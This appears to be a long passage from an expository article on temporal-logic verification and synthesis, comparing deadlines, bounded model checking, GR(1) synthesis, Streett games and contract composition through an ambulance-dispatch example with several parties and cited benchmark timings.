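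| | k = 15 | k = 1,000 (almost 17 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols in the written-out formula | 49 | 3,004 |
| LTL bound on the automaton, with a constant of 1 | about 563 trillion modes | a number with 905 digits |
| Values of the counter | 16 | 1,001 |
| Bits for the counter | 4 | 10 |
| Transitions to search, if the model has a million | at most 16 million | at most about a billion |

At ten million steps a second, the search takes up to 1.6 seconds for the quarter-hour deadline and 100 seconds for the longer one. The enormous numbers in the second row come from a general worst-case formula, which is far too pessimistic here.

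Adding a deadline to this demand does not reduce the work of model checking. Without a deadline, the check needs an automaton with only two modes and a search of at most three million transitions. Even the 15-minute deadline can take about five times as much work. But the deadline gives residents a promise that a monitor can check, a finite counterexample if the policy breaks it, and a search that doesn't have to look for cycles.

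Counters add more work in synthesis than in verification, because a verifier with a finished policy can check one address at a time, while a synthesis algorithm has to track every caller's deadline at once. Ten addresses need 40 bits of counters for k = 15 and 100 bits for k = 1,000. Arteche and Hermo note that in one safety fragment with time limits, writing the limits in binary raises the worst-case time for synthesis from single to double exponential, because ten binary digits can stand for a thousand steps. But in an example from Hermo and colleagues, where a condition must hold for 2¹⁰⁰ steps after each signal, their method finds that a policy exists after examining only two successive states.

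### Limiting the search or the run

A limit on how far ahead a party may refer is different from a limit on how far ahead the verifier looks. Bounded model checking sets the second kind of limit. The verifier makes one copy of the state for each moment from step 0 to step k, then writes a formula in propositional logic that requires the first copy to be an initial state, each later copy to follow from the one before, and at least one copy to be bad. A program called a SAT solver looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds them, they describe a run that violates the requirement. A model with a million states needs 20 bits per copy, so the formula has 320 variables for k = 15 and 20,020 for k = 1,000, plus any that the transitions need.

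If the solver finds no violation, the system is safe for k steps. Suppose every crew starts with no time on duty and each step is a minute. No crew can reach 12 hours on duty before step 720, so a 500-step search would find no violation even if the dispatcher ignored the union's rule.

To turn the result into a full proof, the verifier has to search to a depth called the completeness threshold. If there are no violations up to that depth, there are none beyond it. For an invariant, the threshold is the number of steps in the shortest route to the most distant reachable state. A shortest route never visits a state twice, so a model with a million states has a threshold below a million. The threshold may be far lower, but calculating it can be as hard as the original problem. Without reaching the threshold, bounded model checking is a poor basis for guaranteeing that a model has no faults,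 though it is excellent for finding them.

A third possibility is to treat the run as finite. LTL on finite traces uses nearly the same formulas, but "eventually" now means "before the run ends". This makes the automata simpler, because they read finite sequences, but it doesn't make the hardest problems easier. Artale and colleagues list synthesis for full LTL on finite traces as 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as on infinite traces.

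Combining finite and infinite runs can even increase the computation needed. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* considers infinite runs in which every finite beginning must satisfy a finite-trace formula. Deciding whether such a run exists is EXPSPACE-hard, so it may take exponential memory, while the same question for ordinary LTL takes only polynomial memory.

Finite runs also change what residents get. Suppose the run is a 12-hour shift and every call must get an ambulance before it ends. Someone who calls in the first minute may wait almost 12 hours, while someone who calls in the last minute must be served almost at once. A deadline that starts with each call is much closer to what residents had in mind.

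### Do parties want deadlines anyway?

Defenders of the restriction can reply that residents lose nothing worth having, because they would not be satisfied with a guarantee only that an ambulance will eventually arrive. Clarkson and Schneider's examples of service agreements support this reply, since they specify average response times or the percentage of requests that a service answers within a set time.

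The unbounded promise can be weak. Suppose a dispatcher meets it on every run of a model with a million states. Then no caller waits more than a million minutes, because a longer wait would pass through the same state twice, and the system could repeat that loop for ever and break the promise. A million minutes is almost two years, so residents could have a correct proof that their demand is met even if the ambulance service is useless.

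The reply is convincing for this demand, but somebody still has to choose k. No deadline is the closest to "eventually", because a longer one always comes closer. Fifteen minutes may be generous in the city but impossible in the countryside. A single limit of 40 minutes would suit the outlying district but guarantee people in the city almost nothing. Separate limits would avoid this, but the specification would then explicitly allow some residents to wait longer than others. That might be right, but it is a political decision that can't be derived from the logic.

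Some promises are also achievable only without a deadline. Suppose floods can close a road for any length of time but always recede. A dispatcher that waits for the road to reopen and then sends a crew eventually serves every caller. But for any deadline of k minutes, some flood in the model lasts longer, so no policy can always meet the deadline. The argument about two years does not apply here, because the promise of eventual service depends on the assumption that floods recede. Residents could ask for an ambulance within 15 minutes unless the road is closed. This is still a safety property, but it guarantees nothing to people cut off by the flood.

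Short horizons make it especially hard to rule out harms that build up slowly. If the dispatcher gradually moves standby crews out of a district over five years, every quarter of an hour may look acceptable. Similarly, a crew member can work far too many shifts even if each one is legal. A counter can help here too. If the union wants a limit of 2,000 hours a year, 11 bits per crew member are enough to record the total, and the requirement becomes an invariant that can be checked without looking ahead. A limit on the horizon can therefore restrict the union much less than it seems to, provided the union can get the counter into the world model. If somebody else controls the model, or nobody thought to count the hours, the union cannot state its demand.

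Possible errors in the model are a separate reason to prefer short horizons. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance of a model error per step and n is the number of steps, so a proof gives weaker assurance as n grows. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee for a single 15-minute wait is 98.5 per cent.

But the horizon n is the whole time the dispatcher spends in operation, not the 15-minute deadline, because residents want the limit to apply to every call. Over one day of 1,440 minutes, the guarantee falls to about 24 per cent. To keep it at 99 per cent for a year, the chance of an error would have to be below about one in 52 million per minute. A more realistic approach would be to prove the requirement for a short period, compare the model with what happened, and then prove it again for the next period.

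## What does the GR(1) fragment allow, and why is it fast?

The outlying district wants standby crews to keep coming for as long as crews keep returning to base, and a deadline cannot capture that. GR(1) is a popular fragment of LTL that allows such demands and still has a fast synthesis algorithm. Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar published the algorithm in 2006, and Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues later used it to design hardware (*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, 2011).

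### Three kinds of condition on each side

GR(1) relies on the combination GF p, which means that p keeps happening. A GR(1) requirement is an implication. The left side states what the system may assume about its environment, the right side states what the system must guarantee, and each side has the same three kinds of condition:

(start_E ∧ G step_E ∧ GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (start_S ∧ G step_S ∧ GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)

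| | Assumptions about the environment | Guarantees by the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | every crew is at base | no crew has orders to stand by |
| At every step | a crew without orders stays where it is | only a crew at base gets orders to stand by |
| Again and again | a crew is at base | district 1 has a standby crew, district 2 has one, and so on |

The starting and recurring conditions each describe a single state. A step condition may compare one state with the next but cannot look further ahead. Parties may also refer to the past, because a few extra variables can record what has happened.

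The outlying district's demand is the bottom row of the table:

GF(crew at base) → GF(standby in district 1) ∧ … ∧ GF(standby in district n)

The union's ban on 12-hour shifts can be written as a step guarantee. The residents' demand, G(call → F(ambulance)), is not in a form GR(1) allows, but Bloem and colleagues show how to rewrite such formulas. For a single address, it means the same as GF(no unanswered call). A new yes/no variable, "waiting", becomes true when a call comes in with no ambulance there, and false when an ambulance arrives. The guarantee is then that "waiting" is false infinitely often. If a caller waits forever, the variable stays true and the guarantee fails.

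Each address needs its own variable, because a single variable for the whole city would require moments when nobody is waiting, which is more than residents asked for. With separate variables, GR(1) can express the demands of the union, the residents and the district, while a language of safety properties could express only the union's in full.

### Three nested loops

The synthesis algorithm treats the start and step conditions as the rules of a game between the dispatcher and outside events. A state is winning if the dispatcher can fulfil the recurring part of the requirement from there, whatever happens outside. The algorithm finds the winning states with three nested loops.

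The outer loop starts with every state as a candidate and deletes states until a pass deletes none. For each guarantee, the middle loop starts with no states and adds those from which the dispatcher can make progress towards fulfilling it. The inner loop finds states where the dispatcher is allowed to wait because some assumption fails for as long as the wait lasts.

A set that such a loop reaches by deleting states is a greatest fixpoint, written ν, and a set that it reaches by adding states is a least fixpoint, written μ. Let Pre(S) be the set of states from which the dispatcher can make sure that the next state is in S. Ehlers and Khalimov (2024), in *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis*, write the whole computation in one line. For conditions on states, it becomes:

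W = νZ. ⋀ⱼ μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [(gⱼ ∧ Pre(Z)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬aᵢ ∧ Pre(X))]

The brackets list three ways for a state to qualify. Either guarantee gⱼ holds there and the dispatcher can stay among the candidates Z, or the dispatcher can move a step closer to such a state, or assumption aᵢ is false there and the dispatcher can keep waiting. The symbol ⋀ⱼ means that a state must qualify for every guarantee, and ⋁ᵢ means that one false assumption is enough to justify waiting.

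Suppose there is one crew and two districts, the city and the outlying district. The only assumption is that the crew keeps being at a base, and the guarantees are that each district keeps getting a standby crew.

| State | What holds there | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| Base | the crew is at a base | City, Outlying or Transferred, as the dispatcher chooses |
| City | the city has a standby crew | Road |
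| Outlying | the outlying district has a standby crew | Road |
| Road | neither the assumption nor a guarantee | Road or Base, depending on outside events |
| Transferred | the crew is at a small base in the outlying district, which counts as standby there | Transferred, for ever |

The algorithm begins with all five states as candidates. For the outlying district's guarantee, the middle loop first adds Outlying and Transferred, where the guarantee already holds. In the next round it adds Base, from which the dispatcher can reach either of them in one step. It also adds Road. The dispatcher can't force the crew to come home from there, but either the crew returns and the dispatcher can make progress from Base, or it stays on the road for ever and the assumption fails. City qualifies because it leads to Road, so all five states pass.

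For the city's guarantee, the loop adds City first, then Base, Road and Outlying. It never adds Transferred, where the assumption holds because the crew is always at a base, but the city never gets a standby crew. The outer loop therefore deletes Transferred and repeats both computations with the other four states. No more states drop out, so those four are winning.

The loops give a policy that sends the crew from Base to the city and the outlying district in turn. The policy needs one bit of memory to record which comes next. With n guarantees, it needs a counter from 1 to n.

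### Fast in the number of states

With m assumptions, n guarantees and N states, the algorithm needs O(mnN²) symbolic steps, each of which handles a whole set of states at once. This bound is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of variables, because a system with v yes/no variables can have 2ᵛ states. Adding one variable can double N and quadruple the bound. GR(1) doesn't shrink the world model, so twenty ambulance crews with six states each are enough to make N² a 32-digit number.

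GR(1) synthesis avoids the second exponential of full LTL synthesis, which comes from translating formulas into deterministic automata, where each state and input lead to only one next state. Bloem and colleagues explain that their method skips this translation because the user supplies requirements already in that form. As with CTL, whoever writes the requirements does some of the work the algorithm would otherwise do. The automata also add states, and running many of them together multiplies the state space.

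Bloem and colleagues tested the method on a controller that shares a computer bus among several devices. The requirements guaranteed that each device would, again and again, either have the bus or not be asking for it. Synthesis took a few seconds for two devices, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. Most of that time went to constructing the controller, and only a small part went to deciding whether any controller could meet the requirements. The resulting circuit for ten devices was about a hundred times larger than one designed by hand. Computers have improved since then, but the steep growth shows that a polynomial-time method can still be slow.

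When a scheme has many parties, finding out quickly whether any policy can meet all their demands may be more useful than getting the policy itself. A developer could use GR(1) for this, then train a policy by other means and have it checked.

### Checking a finished policy

Checking a policy doesn't require solving a game, because the policy has already fixed the dispatcher's choices. A policy violates the recurring part of a GR(1) requirement if some run meets every assumption infinitely often but some guarantee only finitely often. To test the city's guarantee, the verifier deletes every state in which the city has a standby crew. It then searches the remaining graph for a fair cycle, which here is a loop that passes through a base and that the system can reach from its starting state. If there is one, the crew can keep returning to base while the city never gets another standby crew.

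If there are several assumptions, each must hold in at least one state of the loop. Emerson and Lei's search for recurring events can check this in linear time. The verifier runs the search once for each guarantee and also checks for broken start or step conditions.

For two districts and a system with a million transitions, the two fair-cycle searches cover at most two million transitions, which takes 0.2 seconds at ten million steps a second. An ordinary LTL checker can test each guarantee with a three-mode automaton, which gives at most four million transitions per guarantee, or 0.8 seconds for both. The general LTL bound for the same formula, which has length 11, is far too high, at about two billion steps, or nearly three and a half minutes.

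So restricting parties to GR(1) saves well under a second in this example, and the fragment is valuable mainly for synthesis.

### How many real requirements fit?

The main evidence comes from a catalogue of 55 LTL patterns that Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published in 1999. Each pattern combines one of eleven kinds of statement, such as "p never happens" or "s responds to p", with one of five scopes, such as the whole run or the time between two events. The catalogue draws on industrial and academic specifications for model checking, and the accompanying survey covered 555 pattern instances.

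In *GR(1) Synthesis for LTL Specification Patterns* (2015), Maoz and Ringert translated 52 of the 55 patterns into GR(1). Each use of a pattern needs at most three extra yes/no variables. The translation can take a lot of computation in general, but they did it once for each pattern and stored the results as templates. A party would only have to fill in the blanks with conditions on single states or statements about the past.

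The three missing patterns are these:

- **P23, precedence after q:** after q has happened, s comes before p.
- **P50, a response chain after q until r:** between q and r, every p leads to s and then t.
- **P55, a constrained chain after q until r:** the same chain, with no z between s and t.

Of the 555 instances in the survey, only one had the form of P23, and none had the form of P50 or P55. P23 seems to fall outside GR(1) because of how the catalogue words it. Suppose that once a major incident has been declared, a public crew must go out before any private one. The catalogue's formula is G¬q ∨ F(q ∧ (¬p W s)), where q is the declaration, p a private crew and s a public one, and W is a version of "until" that allows s never to come. The formula holds if the rule is kept after some declaration, which need not be the first. If declarations keep coming and no public crew ever goes out, it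 requires that private crews eventually stop going out for good, which GR(1) cannot guarantee. A formula about the first declaration would be an ordinary safety property, which GR(1) allows.

The 52 patterns are good evidence that GR(1) suits the requirements engineers and researchers bring to model checkers, but much weaker evidence that it suits those of hospitals, unions or privacy groups. Specifications written for a model checker are unlikely to include requirements that model checkers of the time could not handle, such as comparisons between runs. Maoz and Ringert also point out that requirements written for synthesis might differ from those in the catalogue.

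When they compared their templates with the original formulas, they also found that three of the 110 patterns and negated patterns were wrong because of an error in a translation tool. A different tool fixed the problem, but a union that submitted one of those patterns would have had little chance of noticing the error.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, then tried the patterns on a real robot. The forklift had to keep delivering cargo without hitting obstacles. One version paused for two seconds after each action, and the other ran continuously.

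| | With pauses | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Variables for sensors and motors | 10 | 11 |
| Auxiliary variables from patterns | 12 | 13 |
| Auxiliary variables added by hand | 1 | 2 |
| Time to decide whether a controller exists | 0.2 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Further time to construct it | 1.8 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

More than half the yes/no variables in both versions were auxiliary, and most of those came from translating patterns. In the version with pauses, 23 variables allow about 8.4 million states. With six recurring assumptions and three recurring guarantees, mnN² comes to more than a quadrillion, yet synthesis took two seconds on an ordinary laptop. The bound is therefore little help in predicting how long a small, regular problem will take.

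Writing the requirements was harder than solving them. Maoz and Ringert wanted the robot to leave a station only with cargo, which was possible only if they assumed it could find cargo at every station. They found that assumption too complicated to write in GR(1), so they weakened the guarantee to let the robot leave empty. Since two specialists working with their own templates had to give up part of a requirement, a residents' group would probably need expert help even with demands that GR(1) can express.

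They also had trouble finding out why some sets of requirements were impossible to meet. For one set, the tool's explanation was a 3,735-state strategy for the environment. The program for exploring it was too large to compile, so they worked through the text output by hand. They found that the set was impossible to meet because one assumption let the robot's lift acknowledge the same action twice.

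### "Eventually always" stays out

The hospital wants the destination plan to eventually stop changing, which is written FG(plan unchanged). This reverses the operators in the district's GF requirement, and GR(1) does not allow it as a guarantee. Morgenstern and Schneider (2011) explain in *A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis* that GR(1) accepts a guarantee only if a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise it. In such an automaton, the current mode and input determine the next mode, and the automaton accepts a run if it visits certain marked modes infinitely often. No automaton of this kind can recognise the hospital's requirement.

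Suppose such an automaton existed. If the plan stays fixed for long enough, the automaton must reach a marked mode, because a plan that stays fixed forever satisfies the hospital's requirement. The plan can then change once and stay fixed until the automaton reaches a marked mode again. If this repeats forever, the automaton visits marked modes infinitely often and accepts the run, even though the plan never settles.

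Ehlers and Khalimov use the same kind of requirement, that a robot eventually stays in a stable zone, to show how one property can make GR(1) synthesis inapplicable. They propose a method that covers all of LTL. The hospital's demand does technically fit GR(1) on its own, as GF(plan changes) → GF(false). "False" never holds, so the only way to satisfy the implication is to eventually stop changing the plan. But if residents add their guarantee to the right-hand side, it has no effect, because that side is already impossible to fulfil.

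A requirement can use "eventually always" as a condition. For example, "If the plan eventually settles, the hospital keeps getting a weekly report" is equivalent to GF(plan changes ∨ weekly report), an ordinary recurring guarantee. A party can therefore make a promise depend on the plan settling, but it can't demand that the plan settle when other parties have recurring guarantees.

The hospital could require that the plan stop changing after 90 days, or that it change at most ten times in total. Both are safety properties that need only a counter. As with the residents' deadline, somebody has to choose the number, and a policy that would have settled after its eleventh change fails the limit of ten.

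Excluding the hospital's demand saves almost no computation when verifying a finished policy. A violation is a run in which the plan changes infinitely often, so the verifier only has to look for a reachable loop that contains a change. This is as easy as checking the district's demand, so if the scheme is meant only for verification, there is no computational reason to refuse only the hospital's.

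### Satisfying a requirement by breaking its assumption

An implication is true whenever its left side is false. The dispatcher can therefore satisfy the district's demand by making sure crews stop returning to base. Suppose the five-state game also had a state called Errand, in which the dispatcher can keep the crew driving around forever. The inner loop would accept Errand as a place to wait because the assumption fails there. The district would have a correct proof that the policy meets its requirement, but it would not have a standby crew.

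In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures one. The same thing happened with an early version of the Lego forklift, which assumed that the robot would eventually leave a station if it drove forward, and that its station reading would not change while it stood still. If the robot was still at the station after one step forward, it stopped for good. The environment could then never fulfil the assumption that the robot would leave, so the controller had met its specification.

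GR(1) tools usually prevent part of the problem by reading the implication more strictly:

(start_E → start_S) ∧ (start_E → G(H step_E → step_S)) ∧ ((start_E ∧ G step_E) → (GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ → GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ))

H means "at every step so far". Under this reading, the system must keep its step guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its step assumptions. It can't use an assumption's future failure as a reason to break a step guarantee now. This reading doesn't protect the recurring guarantees in the same way.

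This affects the parties differently. The union's ban is a step guarantee, so the dispatcher must respect it even while keeping crews away from base. The district's guarantee depends on a recurring assumption that the dispatcher can break. Residents could also lose their guarantee if it depends on the same assumption, even though they never asked for a condition.

Assumptions can also fail without the system causing it. If one recurring assumption fails, every recurring guarantee lapses. If the environment breaks a step assumption, the step guarantees lapse too. When a faulty sensor made the forklift's surroundings appear to break an assumption about obstacles, the forklift kept driving forward and no longer stopped for obstacles. A similar failure in the dispatcher's world model could release the dispatcher from the union's ban.

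The simplest fix is to check for the problem before synthesis. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2018) study specifications that let a controller block the assumptions without meeting the guarantees. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues describe a stronger test, which swaps the two players and checks whether the environment could fulfil its assumptions whatever the system did. The district's demand would fail this test because crews return to base only if the dispatcher lets them. The district could instead make its demand depend on crews finishing their calls, if the dispatcher cannot prevent that.

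Another repair is to require a graceful policy, which leaves the environment some way to fulfil all its assumptions, whatever has happened so far. A policy that keeps the crew on an endless errand is not graceful. But gracefulness alone doesn't help when an assumption fails for reasons unrelated to the policy. Robust policies address this by fulfilling as many guarantees as possible when some assumptions fail. Combining the two in the obvious way takes doubly exponential time in the number of assumptions and guarantees, so GR(1) loses its main advantage.

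*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) presents a combination that needs less computation than the obvious one. Before the system starts, the method computes a graceful policy for every subset of the assumptions, so ten assumptions give 1,024 policies. Each policy fulfils as many guarantees as possible if only the assumptions in its subset hold. While the system runs, monitors estimate how likely each assumption is to keep holding, and the system picks a policy at random, with probabilities based on these estimates. In tests, the method finished on problems where the obvious combination ran out of time, and it usually settled on a suitable policy within a few hundred steps.

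Krishna and colleagues prove that the system will almost surely settle on the right policy in the long run, provided the environment isn't an adversary. The system's choices, as long as they are graceful, must not affect which assumptions keep being met, and there must be a limit on how long each of these assumptions can go unmet. Floods of unlimited length would break the second condition. The resulting system is also harder to verify than an ordinary policy. The monitors' estimates approach 0 or 1 without ever reaching them, so the system has infinitely many possible states and the search for fair cycles no longer applies directly.

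If a finished policy has finitely many states, the verifier can protect the district more simply by checking that, from every state the policy can reach, there is still a run in which crews keep returning to base. This check takes time proportional to the size of the graph. But the district couldn't submit it as a requirement, because neither GR(1) nor full LTL can express that such a run remains possible. Whoever runs the scheme would have to apply the check to every conditional requirement.

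## Do cheap requirements stay cheap when many parties submit them?

GR(1) can separately express the residents' demand for ambulances and the outlying district's demand for standby crews. But the policy has to satisfy both, and no single GR(1) formula is equivalent to the two together. How much this matters depends on whether the task is to check a finished policy or construct a new one, and on how the scheme combines the demands.

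### Two GR(1) demands can leave GR(1)

For a single address, the residents unconditionally require GF(no unanswered call). The district requires GF(crew at base) → GF(standby crew). Whether a run meets these requirements depends only on which states it visits infinitely often. The table starts with one kind of recurring state and adds the others one at a time.

| What keeps recurring | Residents' demand | District's demand | Both together |
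|---|---|---|---|
| a caller is waiting and every crew is on the road | broken | met | broken |
| also: nobody is waiting | met | met | met |
| also: a crew is at base | met | broken | broken |
| also: the district has a standby crew | met | met | met |

A GR(1) requirement cannot follow the pattern in the last column, where the joint demand is broken in the first row, met in the second and broken again in the third. A run meets the recurring part of a GR(1) requirement if some assumption fails to recur or if every guarantee recurs. Adding more recurring states never stops an assumption or a guarantee from recurring. So if the requirement is broken in the first row, all its assumptions recur there and in every later row. The run can then meet the requirement in the second row only if every guarantee recurs. Those guarantees also recur in the third row, so the requirement is met there as well.

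Conditions on the start of a run or on single steps don't help, because neither demand depends on how a run begins. Extra variables that record the past don't help either, because the same argument applies to loops in the system combined with those variables.

Some demands can be combined and stay in GR(1). If two parties make the same assumptions, their formulas A → G₁ and A → G₂ are together equivalent to A → (G₁ ∧ G₂), which has the GR(1) form. The union's ban can be combined with any of these demands under the stricter reading that GR(1) tools use, because under that reading a step guarantee doesn't depend on recurring assumptions. Demands are harder to combine when parties rely on different recurring assumptions, or when one party relies on an assumption and another on none.

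### What it costs to pool the assumptions

The scheme could force the demands back into GR(1) by pooling everybody's assumptions on the left and everybody's guarantees on the right:

GF(crew at base) → (GF(standby crew) ∧ GF(no unanswered call))

The residents' guarantee then lapses if crews stop returning to base. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) includes an operation of this kind, called merging. In the paper, a contract is a pair of assumptions and guarantees, and merging two contracts joins their assumptions and joins their guarantees. Merging is exact and needs no difficult computation, but by definition the merged guarantees bind only when both sets of assumptions hold.

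The damage grows with the number of parties. Suppose 30 parties each rely on a different assumption, and each assumption independently has a 99 per cent chance of holding. If the demands stay separate, each party has a 99 per cent chance of being able to count on its guarantee. If the scheme pools them, that chance falls to about 74 per cent for everyone, because all 30 assumptions must hold.

### Many demands are easy to check but hard to synthesise

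Keeping the demands separate instead leads to a Streett condition. A Streett pair consists of two sets of states, E and C. A run satisfies the pair if it visits E only finitely often or C infinitely often. For the district, E contains the states with a crew at base, and C contains the states with a standby crew.

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* that a GR(1) formula with several assumptions and guarantees can also be turned into a single pair. They add two counters to the system. The first waits for assumption 1, then for assumption 2, and so on, and returns to zero after the last, so it returns to zero infinitely often if and only if every assumption holds infinitely often. The second does the same for the guarantees. E is the set of states where the first counter is at zero, and C is the set where the second is at zero. With one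 assumption and five guarantees, the counters multiply the number of states by 2 × 6 = 12.

If every party has its own assumptions, the joint demand has one pair per party. A verifier with a finished policy can still check the pairs one at a time, running one linear-time search for each pair. Each search looks for a fair cycle, which is a reachable loop that passes through E and avoids C.

A synthesis algorithm can't split the work in this way. A policy that serves the district may be useless to the residents, and two policies that each satisfy one party don't combine into one that satisfies both. Gutierrez and colleagues cite an upper bound for solving a Streett game. With S states, T transitions and k pairs, it is proportional to

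T · Sᵏ⁺¹ · k · k!

where k! is the number of ways to put k pairs in order. For one pair this is T · S², which is polynomial. Each further pair raises the exponent by one. The table takes a small game with 1,000 states and 10,000 transitions, again with ten million steps a second and a constant of 1. It also assumes that the finished policy adds no states of its own.

| Pairs | Checking a finished policy | Upper bound for solving the game |
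|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 2 | 0.002 seconds | 46 days |
| 3 | 0.003 seconds | about 570 years |
| 5 | 0.005 seconds | about 19 billion years |
| 30 | 0.03 seconds | a number of years with 117 digits |

The bound may be far too pessimistic for regular problems, as it was for the Lego forklift. But unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve all Streett games in polynomial time when the number of pairs is unlimited. This follows from Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla's 1988 proof that deciding who wins such a game is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

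Whether the fast GR(1) algorithm works depends on how many different sets of recurring assumptions the parties submit. If a hundred parties accept the same list of assumptions, they submit one pair between them, and the algorithm still works. If even two parties disagree about what to assume, they need a slower algorithm.

### Combining contracts can also leave the fragment

In a large system, different organisations may build different components, each with its own contract. To find out what the whole system guarantees, somebody has to combine the contracts and remove the variables that are internal to a component. Narter and colleagues show that this removal can also turn GR(1) formulas into formulas that are not GR(1).

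Suppose a private ambulance firm's crews arrive at the hospital on a schedule that the firm doesn't disclose. The requirement is that if its crews keep arriving, they keep finding the door open:

GF(crew arrives) → GF(crew arrives ∧ door open)

The hospital wants to know what this means for the door under any schedule the firm might have. If the door is shut infinitely often, the firm's crews could arrive only at those moments and never find it open. The hospital can therefore rule out a violation only if the door eventually stays open permanently. This condition, FG(door open), has the same "eventually always" form that kept the hospital's own demand for a settled destination plan out of GR(1).

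The procedures by Narter and colleagues stay inside GR(1) by returning approximations. Depending on the operation, the result is proved to be either at least as strong as the exact formula or at most as strong. For the hospital door, the strengthening method gives G(door open), which forbids the hospital from ever shutting the door. This is sound in that the firm's crews will never be locked out permanently, but it rules out many acceptable policies.

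Such losses were common in their tests. They compared their procedures with exact answers on 8,000 random problems for weakening and 8,000 for strengthening, and found no unsound results. On the problems with a non-trivial answer, the weakened formulas were exact in 78.6 per cent of cases and the strengthened ones in only 35.3 per cent. Random formulas may not resemble real contracts, so these rates are a poor guide to what a union or a hospital would lose.

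The experiments also give some idea of what makes strengthening slow. In one family of yes/no problems, it took 0.06 seconds with two variables to remove, 27 seconds with six and more than 600 seconds with eight. Increasing the number of recurring conditions from one to eight mattered much less, raising the time from 0.03 to 0.22 seconds.

An exact method based on automata coped worse with recurring guarantees but better with variables to remove. It took 0.003 seconds with one recurring guarantee, 1.1 seconds with four and 62 seconds with five, and it exceeded 300 seconds with six. With seven variables to remove, it took 7.8 seconds, compared with 137 for the approximate method. Approximation therefore scales better when many parties add recurring guarantees about things everyone can see, but the exact method may be faster when a few parties have many variables to hide. The exact method's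 answer, though, is an automaton that may have no GR(1) equivalent.

### Promises that wait for each other

So far, the parties have submitted requirements and left the dispatcher to meet them. But some parties also control part of what happens. For example, the hospital decides when to take over patients from waiting crews, and the dispatcher may be able to meet the requirements only if the hospital does so promptly.

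Filippidis and Murray (2018), in *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, study how such agents can rely on one another. They warn of circular promises. In the ambulance example, the dispatcher could promise that whenever the hospital releases its waiting crews, the dispatcher will later spread patients across other hospitals. The hospital could promise that whenever the dispatcher spreads patients, the hospital will later release its waiting crews. If neither ever acts, both have kept their promises. Each promise is harmless alone, and a verifier that checks them one at a time would pass both.

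To avoid this, each agent's assumption about another should be something the other can fulfil without recurring promises in return. Filippidis and Murray prove that sometimes no such assumption can be written in GR(1). In their counterexample, one player has two recurring goals, and the other controls a fork with one branch leading towards each goal. The first player needs the other to keep taking both branches. For either goal alone, there is a recurring assumption that the other player can fulfil and that is enough for the first player, but no GR(1) assumption over the existing variables works for both goals together.

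A variable that records which goal comes next would solve the problem, but Filippidis and Murray prefer to divide the game into a stack of smaller games, each with its own assumptions. Winning one game leads to the next until the player reaches the goal. Their algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of states and linear in the number of recurring goals, so extra goals add little computation in this setting. However, it produces contracts as large decision diagrams, which Filippidis and Murray describe as indigestible for humans, so a party would have to accept obligations that it cannot read.

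### When the parties are players

Rational verification can be used to study which outcomes are stable when parties act in their own interest. It treats the system as a game and examines what happens if every player chooses its strategy sensibly. The version by Gutierrez and colleagues has N players and a finite set of states. At each step every player chooses an action, and the actions together determine the next state. A strategy is a finite-state machine that chooses a player's actions based on what everyone has done so far. Each player also has a goal, written as a formula, and receives 1 if the run satisfies it and 0 otherwise.

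A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The central question, called E-Nash, is whether some equilibrium produces a run that satisfies a given specification φ. In the ambulance example, the players could be the hospital, the private firm and the dispatcher, and φ could be the residents' demand.

| Players' goals | Specification φ | Complexity of E-Nash |
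|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | fixed-parameter tractable in the number of players |

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the size of the input and c is a constant. The function f may grow very fast, but the exponent of n must not depend on k. Restricting goals from LTL to GR(1) makes this question much easier, reducing its complexity from that of LTL synthesis to that of LTL model checking.

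For each player, the algorithm first finds the states from which all the others together could prevent that player from ever reaching its goal. This takes polynomial time because it amounts to solving a Streett game with a single pair. The algorithm then goes through every possible set of winners. For each set, it deletes all moves that would take a loser to a state where the others could no longer stop it, then searches the remaining moves for a run that satisfies φ and the goals of all the winners.

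Such a run is stable because no party can do better by changing its strategy. The winners already meet their goals. If the private firm loses and changes its strategy, the others switch to the strategy that prevents it from meeting its goal. They can do this at any time, because a GR(1) goal of the kind used here depends only on what keeps recurring.

The computation can be slow because the algorithm may have to search every possible set of winners. Each party either wins or loses, so N parties give 2ᴺ sets. If each search takes one second, five parties give 32 sets and take about half a minute, while 30 parties give 1,073,741,824 sets and take about 34 years. The algorithm may stop early if it finds a suitable equilibrium. But a regulator would more likely ask whether φ holds in every equilibrium, and confirming that it does requires going through all the sets.

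The number of joint actions and the number of states also grow with N. If each player has two actions, 30 players have more than a billion joint actions in every state, so even writing down the game is impractical. The method also gives each player's goal its own counters, which, according to Gutierrez and colleagues, multiplies the number of states by |γ|ᴺ, where |γ| is the size of a goal. Since N is an exponent on part of the input, the argument proves polynomial time for every fixed number of players, which is weaker than fixed-parameter tractability. The difference disappears if each goal has only one assumption and one guarantee, because such goals need no counters.

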